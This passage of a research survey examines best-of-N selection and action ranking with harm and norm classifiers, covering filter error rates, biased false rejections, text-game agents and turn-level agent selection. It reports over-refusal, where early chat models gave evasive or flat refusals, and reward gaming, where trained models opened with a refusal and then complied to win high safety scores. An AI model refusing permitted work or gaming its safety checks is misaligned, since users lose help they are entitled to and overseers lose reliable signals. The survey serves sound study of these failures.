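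The prompts were all adversarial, so the 13.4% figure doesn't measure how often ordinary users would get an unsafe answer. Harmless questions yield far fewer unsafe candidates, and helpful answers to them are rarely harmful. A stronger filter would also reduce contamination, though perhaps not by much on prompts like these. *RealGuard* (2026) compares filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful responses a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Across five test sets, Llama Guard 3 scores 65.1 and a newer filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B in its strict setting, scores 81.3. On HarmBench alone, their scores are much closer, at 84.8 and 87.1.

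The theorems assume independent draws. They apply to multi-action plans if the system samples whole plans independently and scores each as a unit, but not to a search that uses the scores to decide what to generate next. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such a search would amplify the filter's errors more, since it steers generation toward high scores, but they didn't test this.

Finally, the experiment stops at N = 256, far too few draws to test what happens in the limit. Skywork's safe responses had the heavier upper tail within these sets, but a rare kind of unsafe response with a still higher reward could be missing from them. Based on the theory, a designer can check for this in a larger sample by counting the safe and unsafe survivors above each reward level and scaling the counts to the intended N. If the expected number of unsafe survivors above some level reaches one while the expected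 number of safe ones is still well below one, ranking by reward is likely to return an unsafe answer. The check needs reliable labels for the survivors with the highest rewards, which the HarmBench classifier may not be able to provide.

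## Human checks on text selected by harm classifiers

The experiments that filtered for safety and then ranked for reward used a second classifier to decide which outputs were harmful, while other studies asked people to judge. The oldest of these human studies date from 2021 and 2022, and their generators and classifiers were so much weaker than today's that the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The ways in which people disagreed with the classifier scores are more likely to still apply.

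### How often harm gets through a filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a story generator that never introduces an injury to a character. Given three sentences of a story, a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction generated candidates for the fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that each candidate introduced an injury, and the system returned the first one that scored below about 0.2%. If 100 candidates failed, it returned nothing.

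To test the classifier, the researchers had people label 100,033 unfiltered proposals. Two people labelled each proposal, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers judged 2,447 proposals injurious, and the baseline classifier passed two of them. That is a rate of about 82 per 100,000 injurious proposals, which the paper calls the false negative rate.

Readers of the stories care about the share of accepted sentences that contain an injury. The classifier rejected 25.5% of the harmless proposals, which left about 72,700 accepted sentences, two of them injurious, or 2.8 per 100,000. Most proposals were harmless, so this rate is far below the classifier's miss rate of 82 per 100,000 injurious proposals. If half of all proposals were injurious and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, about 110 in every 100,000 accepted sentences would contain an injury.

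Even the figure of 2.8 is slightly off, because it gives too much weight to easy prompts. Suppose half of the prompts are peaceful scenes and half are battle scenes. For peaceful scenes, 90% of proposals pass, and none of the accepted sentences contains an injury. For battle scenes, 10% pass, and 1 in 1,000 of the accepted sentences contains an injury. Battle scenes supply only a tenth of the accepted sentences in a test set, so the failure rate in the test set is 1 in 10,000. But in use, the system keeps drawing proposals for each prompt until one passes, so battle scenes supply half of the output and the failure rate is 1 in 2,000.

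Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by sampling 100 more proposals for each prompt and measuring the share a that passed. They then gave each accepted sentence a weight of 1/a:

failure rate = (sum of 1/a over accepted injurious sentences) / (sum of 1/a over all accepted sentences).

The baseline classifier had 3.0 failures per 100,000, and the classifier had 2.2 after adversarial training, in which contractors wrote injurious sentences that it accepted and the researchers added them to its training data. The difference means little because each classifier passed exactly two injurious sentences, and the 95% intervals run from 0 to 7.0 and from 0 to 5.6. The researchers think even these intervals are too narrow, since a rare failure on a hard prompt would carry a large weight and the sample probably missed some. The first two labellers also disagreed on 391 proposals, and if people overlooked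 even a handful of injuries, the true rate could be several times the estimate.

Adversarial training made deliberate attacks harder. With a tool that suggested word changes, contractors needed 26 minutes on average to find an injurious sentence that the final classifier accepted, compared with 13 minutes for the baseline classifier.

Filtering barely reduced quality. When raters compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one, they preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time with the final classifier, where 50% would mean no loss. But the selection pressure was low. The researchers limited the divergence from the unfiltered generator to 0.5, less than the 0.81 nats produced by choosing the best of five candidates, so we can't infer from this result how well sentences would read if each were chosen for the lowest injury score among hundreds.

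### Acceptable text that a filter discards

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports signs that the losses of harmless text fall heavily on certain subjects. This matters because losing a quarter of the harmless proposals would do little damage if the losses were random.

Researchers at DeepMind tried several ways to make a language model less toxic. They removed toxic documents from its training data, steered its text during generation, and selected among its outputs. The selection method was close to best-of-4. The system drew up to four continuations, stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring one. They measured the effect with a different classifier, Perspective API, trained on online comments. With selection alone, the chance that at least one of 25 outputs for a harmless prompt counted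 as toxic fell from 44% to 5%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per method. Across the methods, the average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, so this amount of optimization reduced perceived toxicity.

Human ratings often disagreed with Perspective on the text it still scored as very toxic, above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the strongest interventions, people considered most of this text harmless, so most of these cases were false rejections. Only three continuations scored that high when the researchers combined all their methods, so there is little evidence for the most extreme case. Raters also agreed with each other only moderately.

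Much of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 50 of every 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 45 toxic texts and about 10 harmless ones, so most flags are right. If only one text in 1,000 is toxic, the same classifier flags about one toxic text and still about 10 harmless ones, so nearly all of its flags are wrong.

Some kinds of harmless text were wrongly flagged more often than others. In the original model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. After the strictest filtering of the training data, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. One of the researchers read 50 of these flagged continuations containing "gay" and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and the rest unclear. This is one person's rough estimate, but it suggests that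 a large part of the text still being flagged was ordinary text about gay people.

Over many requests, a consistent bias in false rejections can remove a subject almost entirely. Suppose every candidate for a prompt is acceptable, each has a 20% chance of mentioning a gay character, and the classifier scores those that do slightly below the rest. Best-of-4 then returns a candidate with a gay character only when all four have one, which happens 0.16% of the time. Even a tiny bias has this effect. Replacing best-of-4 with a threshold low enough to pass every acceptable candidate would keep the rate at 20%.

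Average toxicity figures don't reveal this effect, and neither does a language model's loss, a common measure of text quality. The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of a word) in real text. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that passes every text with probability at least ε raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n. A filter that blocked 99% of texts about actresses would therefore add at most 0.046 to the loss on a 100-token text about one. The original model's loss on such sentences was about 3.4, so the change would be easy to overlook.

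Classifier scores can also differ between groups of text that people rate about the same. The researchers prompted the original model with tweets in African-American English and in White-aligned English. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25, as scored by Perspective, was 72% for the African-American English prompts and 59% for the White-aligned ones. Human raters gave the two groups nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10, though they rated only 100 samples from each.

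### Safe answers that avoid the question

A candidate can deserve its high norm score and still be useless. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes early Anthropic chat models that gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question and recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

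They trace the problem to how they collected data. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and, at each turn, picked the *more* harmful of two. These comparisons taught the scorer what to avoid but contained few examples of a skilful answer to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to dissuade the user. A flat "I can't answer that" was enough to score very well. After training, the models' harmlessness scores lay in the upper tail of the comparison data, while their helpfulness scores stayed within its normal range. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this.

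These models were trained with reinforcement learning, not best-of-N, but the researchers also tested the scorers directly. A scorer trained only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful of two answers. Best-of-N with such a scorer would tend to choose less helpful candidates at any N above 1.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) sampled 16 replies, ranked them with a harmlessness scorer and showed the best two to a crowdworker who was trying to make the assistant misbehave. This assistant was the hardest to make misbehave of the four kinds they tested, at every model size. They report that it tended to stay harmless by being evasive, even though its scorer was also trained on helpfulness comparisons.

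That remark rests on the researchers' impression. They didn't count evasive replies or try any N other than 16. Still, the remark is what one would expect if refusals score highest. If 10% of the generator's replies to a prompt are refusals and the scorer ranks them above everything else, best-of-4 returns a refusal 34% of the time and best-of-16 81% of the time.

The loss comes from leaving usefulness out of the score. It isn't overoptimization by the true standard, since careful raters who judge only harm would agree that a refusal is harmless. The size of the loss also depends on the task. A story about a quarrel has many peaceful next sentences that are as good as a violent one, which may be why the injury filter reduced quality so little, but the safest response to a dangerous request is often a refusal.

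Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained a model to predict whether a reply from DeepMind's chat system Sparrow broke a given rule, such as a ban on threats or a requirement to answer the user's question. They trained other models to predict which reply people would prefer. Sparrow could generate several replies, half of them with evidence from a web search, and rank them using both kinds of score. When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations, and raters still preferred its replies to those of simpler systems. These results don't isolate the effect of ranking, because reinforcement learning also contributed to them.

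### The amount of undetected harm and its share

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) provides current evidence on what happens to undetected harm under optimization. It trained a generator instead of selecting from a fixed one, so its results bear on best-of-N only indirectly. The classifier was Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. In the main setup, the reward for a response to a harmful prompt was one minus that probability. The generator, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training made the responses with higher rewards more likely.

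Systems that use such a classifier often send uncertain cases to a stronger one, so the most worrying errors are harmful responses that Jev passes with high confidence, here at least 93%. The researchers tracked these "passed" responses, using another classifier, Qwen3Guard, to decide what was harmful. In the main run, passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. Per 10,000 responses, the change looks like this:

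| | First 50 training steps | Steps 150–299 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful responses | 1,030 | 300 | −71% |
| Those that Jev confidently passed | 148 | 54 | −64% |
| Those that Jev flagged or was unsure about | 882 | 246 | −72% |
| Passed responses as a share of all harmful ones | 14% | 18% | |

The amount of passed harm fell by almost two thirds, but the other harm fell faster, so passed harm made up more of what remained. The increase in its share was too small to be statistically significant in this run. Across 11 runs with this kind of reward, the amount fell every time, significantly in seven, and the share rose in 37 of 44 comparisons. (Each run contributes four comparisons, with different definitions of harm, so they aren't independent.)

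The amount of passed harm can also rise. In two runs, Lee and colleagues replaced the probability with a pass-or-fail score, giving full reward to any response that Jev rated more likely harmless than harmful. Passed harm then rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. The models still did better than the untrained one on HarmBench, so a team that looked only at that benchmark would have missed the increase.

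One possible explanation is that harmless responses scored even higher than the harmful ones that Jev passed. A probability reward is higher for a response with a 0.1% estimated chance of harm than for one with 5%, while a pass-or-fail reward is the same for both. The researchers point to a different effect: with the pass-or-fail reward, all eight responses to a harmful prompt received the same reward in 92% of groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. With the probability reward, this happened in 70–75% of groups.

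The amount of undetected harm in best-of-N depends on the same ordering. In the earlier example with 1% overrated candidates, best-of-2 cuts bad outputs from 40% to 17%, but overrated ones rise from 1% to 2% of all outputs and from 2.5% to 12% of the bad ones. If the overrated candidates scored just below the acceptable ones, a larger N would soon remove them.

The researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, and measured passed harm with two reference classifiers. Passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard's labels. It rose in both runs according to the labels from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but the increase was significant in only one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the increase began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. No person checked these responses, but the pattern suggests that training for high safety scores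 can produce responses that open with a refusal and still comply.

The probability reward also made answers to ordinary questions worse. In two runs, another model rated the trained Llama's answers better than the original's only 23% and 34% of the time, and their average length fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283. When the researchers added a helpfulness score for ordinary prompts, the trained model won 59% and 53% of the comparisons, and passed harm still fell. Much of the loss therefore came from what the reward left out, as with Anthropic's early models.

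Human labels cast doubt on these classifier-based figures. Two people examined 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two other Llama runs, which had a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model. Of 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe or controversial, 13.3% had a final human label of "harmful". Of the 18 that Qwen3Guard classified as unsafe, which is the definition used in the table, two (11.1%) had that label. Qwen3Guard therefore seems to overstate, by a factor of seven to nine, the level of harm that Jev passed. The audit can't confirm that this level fell, because it included no responses from early in training.

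The two people also agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, and they never both called the same response harmful when the classifier had confidently passed it. One person's label settled most disagreements. The norm itself may therefore be unclear in many of these cases. Two stronger classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each flagged only one of the ten confidently passed responses whose final human label was "harmful".

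Shared errors also appeared on a fixed test set with 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. Jev confidently passed 30 of them, and Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of those 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, the overlap would have been about three. A second classifier can therefore miss much of the harm that the first one misses. In the human audit, about 0.1% of the responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful. Since nearly all responses fall into that group, it may contain about as much real harm as the responses that Jev passed and Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe. Each of these estimates is based on two harmful responses, so either could be off by several times.

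## Agents that choose their actions by a norm score

An agent makes many choices, and each action changes the situation it faces next. A system can withhold a harmful sentence after writing it, but an agent can't always recover a file it has deleted. Researchers have studied such choices mainly in text-based games, where they can label the possible actions in advance and don't need a second classifier to judge the result.

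### A classifier with a veto

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every point where the player does something morally relevant. They graded harmful actions from 1 to 3, with trespassing as 1, theft as 2 and killing a person as 3. An agent's immorality is the sum of its grades for harm to others over one episode of at most 100 actions.

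The basic agent, CALM, has two parts. A fine-tuned GPT-2 model reads the scene and proposes a list of commands. A second network, trained by trial and error in the game, estimates how many points each command will eventually earn. The agent then picks a command at random, strongly favouring those with higher estimates.

The researchers added a norm classifier, a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on the commonsense part of ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios with moral labels. If the classifier's immorality score for a command exceeds 0.39, the agent subtracts 10 from that command's estimated points. This divides the odds of choosing the command over any unflagged one by about 22,000, effectively vetoing it. The procedure is close to filter-then-rank, with the estimated points as the reward. But if the classifier flags every command, the subtractions cancel out and the agent chooses as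 if it had no classifier.

Another version of the agent used the games' own labels in place of the classifier.

| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of points earned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CALM without a classifier | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Classifier as a veto | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Classifier's graded score as a penalty | 2.42 | 3.1% |
| True labels as a veto | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The classifier reduced immorality by 39%. The paper's text gives the figure as 64%, but its table doesn't support that. Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games. The veto barely lowered the agents' scores, but they earned so few points that this is a weak test. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so a more competent player would more often have to choose between earning points and avoiding immoral actions.

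Selecting actions with true labels lowered immorality by 3.00 points, to 0.13, so the generator nearly always offered an acceptable action. Selecting with the classifier lowered it by 1.23 points, or 41% as much, to 1.90. Most of that remaining immorality therefore comes from the classifier's mistakes, though this attribution is rough because agents that choose differently also reach different scenes.

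The classifier was weak by today's standards, scoring 63.4% on a hard test set of moral questions. To measure how well it worked in the games, the researchers generated 100 commands at each step of the expert walkthroughs and found an area under the ROC curve of 72.5%. They set the threshold so that the classifier would wrongly reject 10% of acceptable commands.

The graded penalty subtracts ten times the classifier's score, which makes it the closest of these methods to strict best-of-N. It did worse than the veto on both measures. With a threshold, commands that score 0.05 and 0.25 for immorality are equally acceptable, and the choice between them depends on their estimated points. The graded penalty divides the second command's odds by about seven, even if the difference between the scores is noise. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the poorer result to this noise. The graded penalty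 also penalizes a command that scores 0.4 less than the veto does, which could explain some of the extra harm.

A second classifier, trained to estimate how pleasant a situation is, was worse at identifying immoral commands, with an area under the curve of 59.4%. Average immorality was 2.44 when this classifier was used as a veto. But it reduced immorality from the worst actions, those graded 3, to 0.040, compared with 0.054 for the commonsense classifier. Such actions are rare, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier point that a classifier's overall error rate doesn't determine how it handles the most harmful candidates.

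How an agent uses the labels matters as well. When the researchers trained an agent on the game reward minus half a point for each immoral action, immorality was still 1.26 with perfect labels. The agent can still gain from an immoral action that earns more than the penalty, while the veto is too large for most rewards to outweigh. Hendrycks and colleagues note that learning from consequences has one advantage over a veto, because some actions turn out to be immoral only once their results are known.

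### Choosing among ten written actions

The classifier in the games read only the command, with the word "I" in front. "I pull the lever" therefore gets the same score whether the lever opens a door or drops somebody into a pit. *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) measured how much such missing information matters. Its 12,000 short stories each have a norm, a situation, a goal and two actions that reach the goal, one that follows the norm and one that breaks it. On stories with unfamiliar norms, a classifier that saw only the action was right 84% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 92% when it also saw the norm, and to 93% with the situation and goal added. On pairs of actions that differ by only a few words, accuracy for the same three inputs was 80%, 87% and 90%.

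Emelin and colleagues then used the best-informed of these classifiers for strict best-of-10. A language model wrote ten actions for a new situation, and the system returned the one with the highest probability of following the norm, or of breaking it when that was the instruction. Three people rated each result. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for following or breaking the norm as instructed rose from 0.66 to 0.83. For actions that were supposed to follow the norm, it rose from 0.69 to 0.86. Ratings for reaching the goal hardly changed.

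This is good evidence that moderate selection by a norm classifier improves human ratings of written actions. But 0.86 is well below what ten candidates make possible. If 69% of candidates were acceptable in every situation, all ten would be unacceptable about once in 120,000 sets, so a perfect classifier would almost never fail. The remaining failures must come from classifier errors or from situations where the generator rarely writes anything acceptable. In one example, the norm was to keep pets on a leash and the goal was to tire out an energetic dog. The selected action was to take the dog on a short walk every day, which doesn't explicitly break the norm but doesn't mention a leash and won't tire the dog. The researchers used ten candidates throughout, and nobody carried out the actions.

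### A better generator can make the agent more harmful

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, returned to the Infocom games with a new generator but kept the same classifier. The new generator had also learned from the moves of agents that play other games perfectly, so it proposed more useful commands. The share of points earned rose from 3.39% to 3.62%, an increase of 6.8%, and the harm score rose from 1.48 to 2.16, an increase of 46%. (The paper gives 6.3% and 31.4% because it divides by the new values instead of the old ones.) This harm score ignores severity and includes harm to the agent itself, so it isn't comparable with the immorality figures above.

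The researchers conclude that the extra training data skewed the generator toward harmful commands. That would raise the share of unacceptable candidates, and the classifier may also have been worse at recognizing the new ones. Either explanation supports the earlier warning that a classifier's results with one generator may not carry over to another.

Their own agent, GALAD, uses Delphi to change the candidates instead of choosing among them. While the generator learns from recorded games, each example counts in proportion to one minus the probability that Delphi gives to the command being bad. The finished generator is about a hundredth of Delphi's size, and the agent doesn't need Delphi during play. GALAD's harm score was 1.26 and it earned 3.76% of the points. Compared with the original veto agent, that is 15% less harm. (The 25% in the paper's abstract matches the drop in harm per percentage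 point of progress.)

Adding a veto to GALAD, based on a smaller model trained the same way as Delphi, didn't help. The harm score was 1.33 with the veto and 1.26 without it. A veto based on the true labels cut it to 0.45, so much of the remaining harm was avoidable. The learned veto probably didn't help because the generator had already learned to avoid most of what Delphi recognizes as bad, leaving commands that a similar classifier also gets wrong.

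The true labels are open to question. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked people to judge 210 labelled scenes, each shown with the 15 preceding turns. The participants considered 81% of the scenes morally relevant and agreed with the "good" or "bad" label only 67% of the time. The original team had labelled actions without regard to context, so breaking into a house is always bad. An agent with perfect labels is therefore perfect only by fairly crude rules, and part of the classifier's apparent error may be disagreement with those rules.

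### Accurate classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI games

The same comparison is possible with newer classifiers. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of 134 text-based games with over 572,000 scenes, labels for 13 kinds of ethical violation, and measures of power-seeking and harm to others' well-being. Each game lists the available actions, so an agent chooses from that list instead of generating candidates.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained one agent per game to earn points, using ten of the games. They also trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation on other games, so the test scenes were unfamiliar to it. On average, the classifiers were right 88.8% of the time. At each step, the final probability of an action was

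(1 − α) × (probability under the trained agent) + α × (probability under the classifier),

where actions that the classifier considers less likely to be violations get a higher probability. At α = 1 the classifier has full control. In the table, random play scores 100, and the last column gives the reduction achieved by the classifier as a share of the reduction achieved with true labels.

| Violation | Classifier accuracy | Agent trained for points | Classifier in control | True labels | Share of possible reduction |
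| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Killing | 92.5% | 162 | 50 | 30 | 71% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 142 | 65 | 34 | 54% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 134 | 71 | 43 | 50% |
| Trespassing | 93.5% | 197 | 83 | 44 | 31% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 172 | 90 | 23 | 13% |

The classifiers for killing and trespassing have almost the same accuracy, yet the killing classifier achieved 71% of the possible reduction and the trespassing classifier 31%. Accuracy over all actions predicts the reduction poorly here because violations are rare. The classifier needs to rank the harmful option below the harmless ones in the same menu. The results also vary widely between games, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

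Part of the gap between classifier and true labels may come from random sampling rather than classification errors. Even when the classifier alone sets the probabilities, the agent samples its action from them, so it can still choose one with a poor score. An agent that always took the top-scoring action might do better, or it might choose the actions the classifier overrates most. The experiment doesn't compare the two methods.

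False rejections were very common. The killing classifier caught 94% of killings, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. Mujtaba and colleagues accept this because they consider missed violations more dangerous, but a false rejection may rule out the action that advances the game.

The agents trained for points earned 29.7% of the available points. With the classifier in full control (α = 1), the agent ignores everything it has learned about the game, and it earned 11.9%, the same as random play. At α = 0.2, the classifier in effect determines only one choice in five, but points had already dropped to 19.2%, a loss of 59% of the trained agent's advantage over random play. Plans in these games take many steps, and changing a single choice can make a plan fail.

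An older method trains the agent from the start with a penalty on actions that a different classifier flags, so the agent can learn plans that avoid them. This agent earned 27.7% of the points, compared with 15.6% for the new method at α = 0.5. Their scores for killing were nearly the same, at 102 and 101, but the new method did better on deception, at 79 against 98. The new method's main advantage is that a developer can change the norm without retraining the agent.

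The paper's "all violations" row averages ten agents, each steered by one classifier, and counts all ten kinds of violation for each agent. An agent steered away from trespassing remains free to lie and kill, so the row's value of 94.7 under classifier control looks like a near-total failure. The row doesn't measure each classifier's effect on its own target, or the behavior of an agent that uses all the classifiers together. It is still a useful warning about narrow norm scores. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to move in the opposite direction from deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a lie as the alternative to a fight.

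### Small errors over many steps

If an agent has a 2% chance of breaking a norm at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of at least one violation in 50 steps is

1 − 0.98^50 = 64%.

To keep this below 5%, the chance per step must be at most about 0.1%. An error rate tolerable in a system that answers one question can therefore be far too high for an agent.

In the Infocom games, Hendrycks and colleagues found that immorality accumulated at a nearly constant rate within an episode, while the agents earned most of their points early. Later actions therefore did about as much harm as earlier ones but earned fewer points. Stopping sooner would have reduced the harm with little loss of points, though the veto still did better than early stopping alone.

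Real errors aren't independent. A classifier that overrates a command in one scene will overrate it again when the agent returns to that scene. Suppose the average of 2% per step comes entirely from one run in ten, where the chance is 20% at every step. Then about 10% of runs contain a violation instead of 64%, but each of those runs contains ten on average. The expected number is one violation per run in both cases. For harms that add up, such as rude messages, the expected number matters. For a harm that is final the first time, such as wiping a database, the share of runs with at least one violation matters more.

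Training can make the errors even less random. In the Infocom experiments, the agent learned to estimate points while the veto was in place. If a harmful command earns points and the classifier misses it, the agent learns to prefer that command, which is a form of the amplification by ranking described earlier.

The factor-N bound extends to a whole run by adding the bounds for each choice. Suppose that in every situation the agent reaches, a single draw from the generator is catastrophic with probability at most q. Then T choices, each among N candidates, include a catastrophic one with probability at most T × N × q. If q is one in 100,000, N is 8 and T is 50, this bound is 0.4%. The condition on q is hard to meet because it must hold even in situations that the developers never tested.

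### Language-model agents that select at every turn

Current language-model agents work in a similar loop, for example by typing a command into a terminal, reading the output and typing the next one. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a generator proposed N commands at every turn. A second, stronger language model read them all and picked the one it judged most likely to make genuine progress, and only that command ran.

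The alternative is to let the agent finish the whole task N times and keep the best attempt. This requires N copies of the environment, which rarely exist when an agent works on somebody's own computer. It also wouldn't enforce a norm there, because a harmful command in a discarded attempt would already have run.

The researchers ran four attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for long command-line work. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over two selector models.

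| Generator | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% |

With N = 2, the results were much like those without selection. The stronger generator did 1.2 percentage points worse at N = 8 than at N = 4. This small drop isn't good evidence of overoptimization, because the share of attempts that ran out of time rose by 1.1 points, as generating and comparing more commands takes longer. Selection also increased token use, to roughly four to six times as many tokens at N = 4 and six to nine times as many at N = 8.

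Selection shortened the runs from 65–70 turns to about 41 at N = 4 and 34–37 at N = 8. The selectors tended to choose commands that edit or test something, and avoided those that repeat a failed step. If each turn had a constant 2% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one would be 76% over 70 turns and 50% over 34. But the chance per turn may not stay constant, because the selectors also tended to choose longer commands that combine several steps, and such a command may carry more risk.

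The selectors had no instruction to enforce a norm, and the experiment hardly measured safety. Another language model checked 36 of the harder tasks for 28 kinds of bad behaviour, including "risky actions". In runs without selection, it found risky actions in 3% for K2-Horizon and 10% for Qwen. With selection, K2-Horizon's rate rose by one percentage point and Qwen's fell by seven. Neither change was statistically significant, and 3% of 36 runs is about one run. These results don't show whether selecting for progress makes an agent more or less careful.

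Bhandari and colleagues also prove that selection at every turn is at least as good as no selection if the chosen actions have a non-negative advantage on average, over the situations that the selecting agent reaches. An action's advantage in a situation is how much better the final result is, on average, if the agent takes that action and then continues without selection than if it makes every choice from there without selection. The result can be anything that adds up over a run, so the theorem also covers norm violations avoided. The selecting agent may reach different situations from the agent whose actions the developers used to test the classifier, so a norm classifier that works well on the old agent's situations could still fail this condition.

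*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does select actions for safety. Before a task, the agent's language model writes a list of safety constraints, such as not deleting protected files. The system then samples several candidate actions, the model combines and rewrites them, and GPT-4o ranks the results for safety and effectiveness. If every candidate violates the constraints, the agent stops. A separate check on actions seems sensible, because *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can judge an action unacceptable and still prefer to take it.

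In a simulated environment with everyday software tools, unsafe behaviour fell from 22.2% to 7.0% of tasks for an agent based on GPT-4, and from 33.1% to 6.3% for one based on Llama-3.1-405B. The agents' helpfulness ratings hardly changed. However, GPT-4 also judged which behaviour was unsafe, and GPT-4o, the related model that selected the actions, may overlook the same harms. Wan and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with human judgments 92.5% of the time, but this average is weak evidence of its accuracy on the actions it ranks highest.

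It is also unclear how much selection contributed. In a separate comparison, writing the constraints without sampling and ranking candidates lowered the GPT-4 agent's rate to 2.1%, below the 7.0% for the full method in the main results. The GPT-3.5 agent's rate under the full method appears as 7.0% in one table and 2.1% in another. Until somebody resolves these discrepancies, the experiment supports the combination of methods more than selection itself.

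### The experiment that is missing

The game experiments measure how much worse an agent does because of classifier errors by holding the task fixed and replacing the classifier with true labels. They don't show how this effect changes with N, and none of the studies discussed here varies N while a commonsense norm model scores an agent's actions. The terminal experiment and the robotics study mentioned earlier both vary N, but the first selects for progress and the second uses predicted safety and task scores.

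Hendrycks and colleagues had most of the necessary data in 2021. For each step of the expert walkthroughs, they had 100 generated commands, each with a true label and a classifier score. Drawing random subsets of N commands and taking the top scorer from each would give the violation rate of best-of-N for a single choice, for N up to almost 100. This method wouldn't cover the situations that an agent reaches through its own choices, so a full test would also have to let agents play at several values of N.

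We can calculate the violation rate for N = 2 from the published area under the curve, if we assume that the area also holds within each scene. If 2% of the candidates break a norm, picking the better-scored of two lowers the rate to 1.1% per step, and the chance of a violation over 50 independent steps falls from 64% to 43%. As explained earlier, we can't tell from the area whether 16 or 100 candidates would lower the rate further.

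## Methods that limit selection pressure, and what they have been shown to do

The simplest protection against overoptimization is to keep N small, but a small N also misses good candidates. The methods in this section allow a large N and instead change how closely the choice follows the score, the score itself, the number of scorers, or the available candidates. Researchers have tested most of these methods on mathematics problems or against a second model, and rarely against human judgments of acceptability.

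### Following the score less closely

Soft best-of-N draws N candidates and picks one at random, with weights proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches strict best-of-N. If scores lie between 0 and 1, it multiplies the frequency of any kind of candidate by at most

N / (1 + (N − 1)·e^(−λ)),

because the best case for a candidate is a score of 1 against rivals that all score 0. This factor stays below e^λ however large N becomes. With λ = 2 and N = 256 it is 7.2, where strict best-of-N allows 256. Aminian and colleagues prove that the divergence from the base distribution is at most the logarithm of the same factor.

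Unlike strict best-of-N, soft best-of-N uses the size of the differences between scores. This helps with a saturated norm classifier, since candidates scoring 0.99997 and 0.99991 get practically the same weight. Converting the scores to log-odds first removes this benefit. With λ = 6.5, the conversion makes the first candidate over 1,000 times as likely to be selected as the second.

Khalaf and colleagues tested soft best-of-N in their simulation where true reward fell as the score rose among the top-scoring responses. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than strict best-of-N from around N = 50 onward. With trained reward models, soft best-of-N matched the peak reward of strict best-of-N and stayed at that level as N grew. When the scores conflicted with true reward across all responses, the best λ was 0, which means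 ignoring the scorer.

In the harmlessness experiment, Aminian and colleagues found that smoothing reduced the decline at large N under their weak scorer, but the decline was small even without smoothing. That scorer, Beaver, wasn't trained to judge harm. Softer selection limits the damage from a scorer that measures the wrong thing, but replacing the scorer would help more.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates (one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ) and picks the one the classifier scores highest. For a given average score, its divergence from the base distribution is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible, but this result doesn't cover how well the outputs meet the true standard. The method's only setting, μ, is continuous, so a designer can choose a fractional average, such as 2.4 candidates.

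### Finding where to stop

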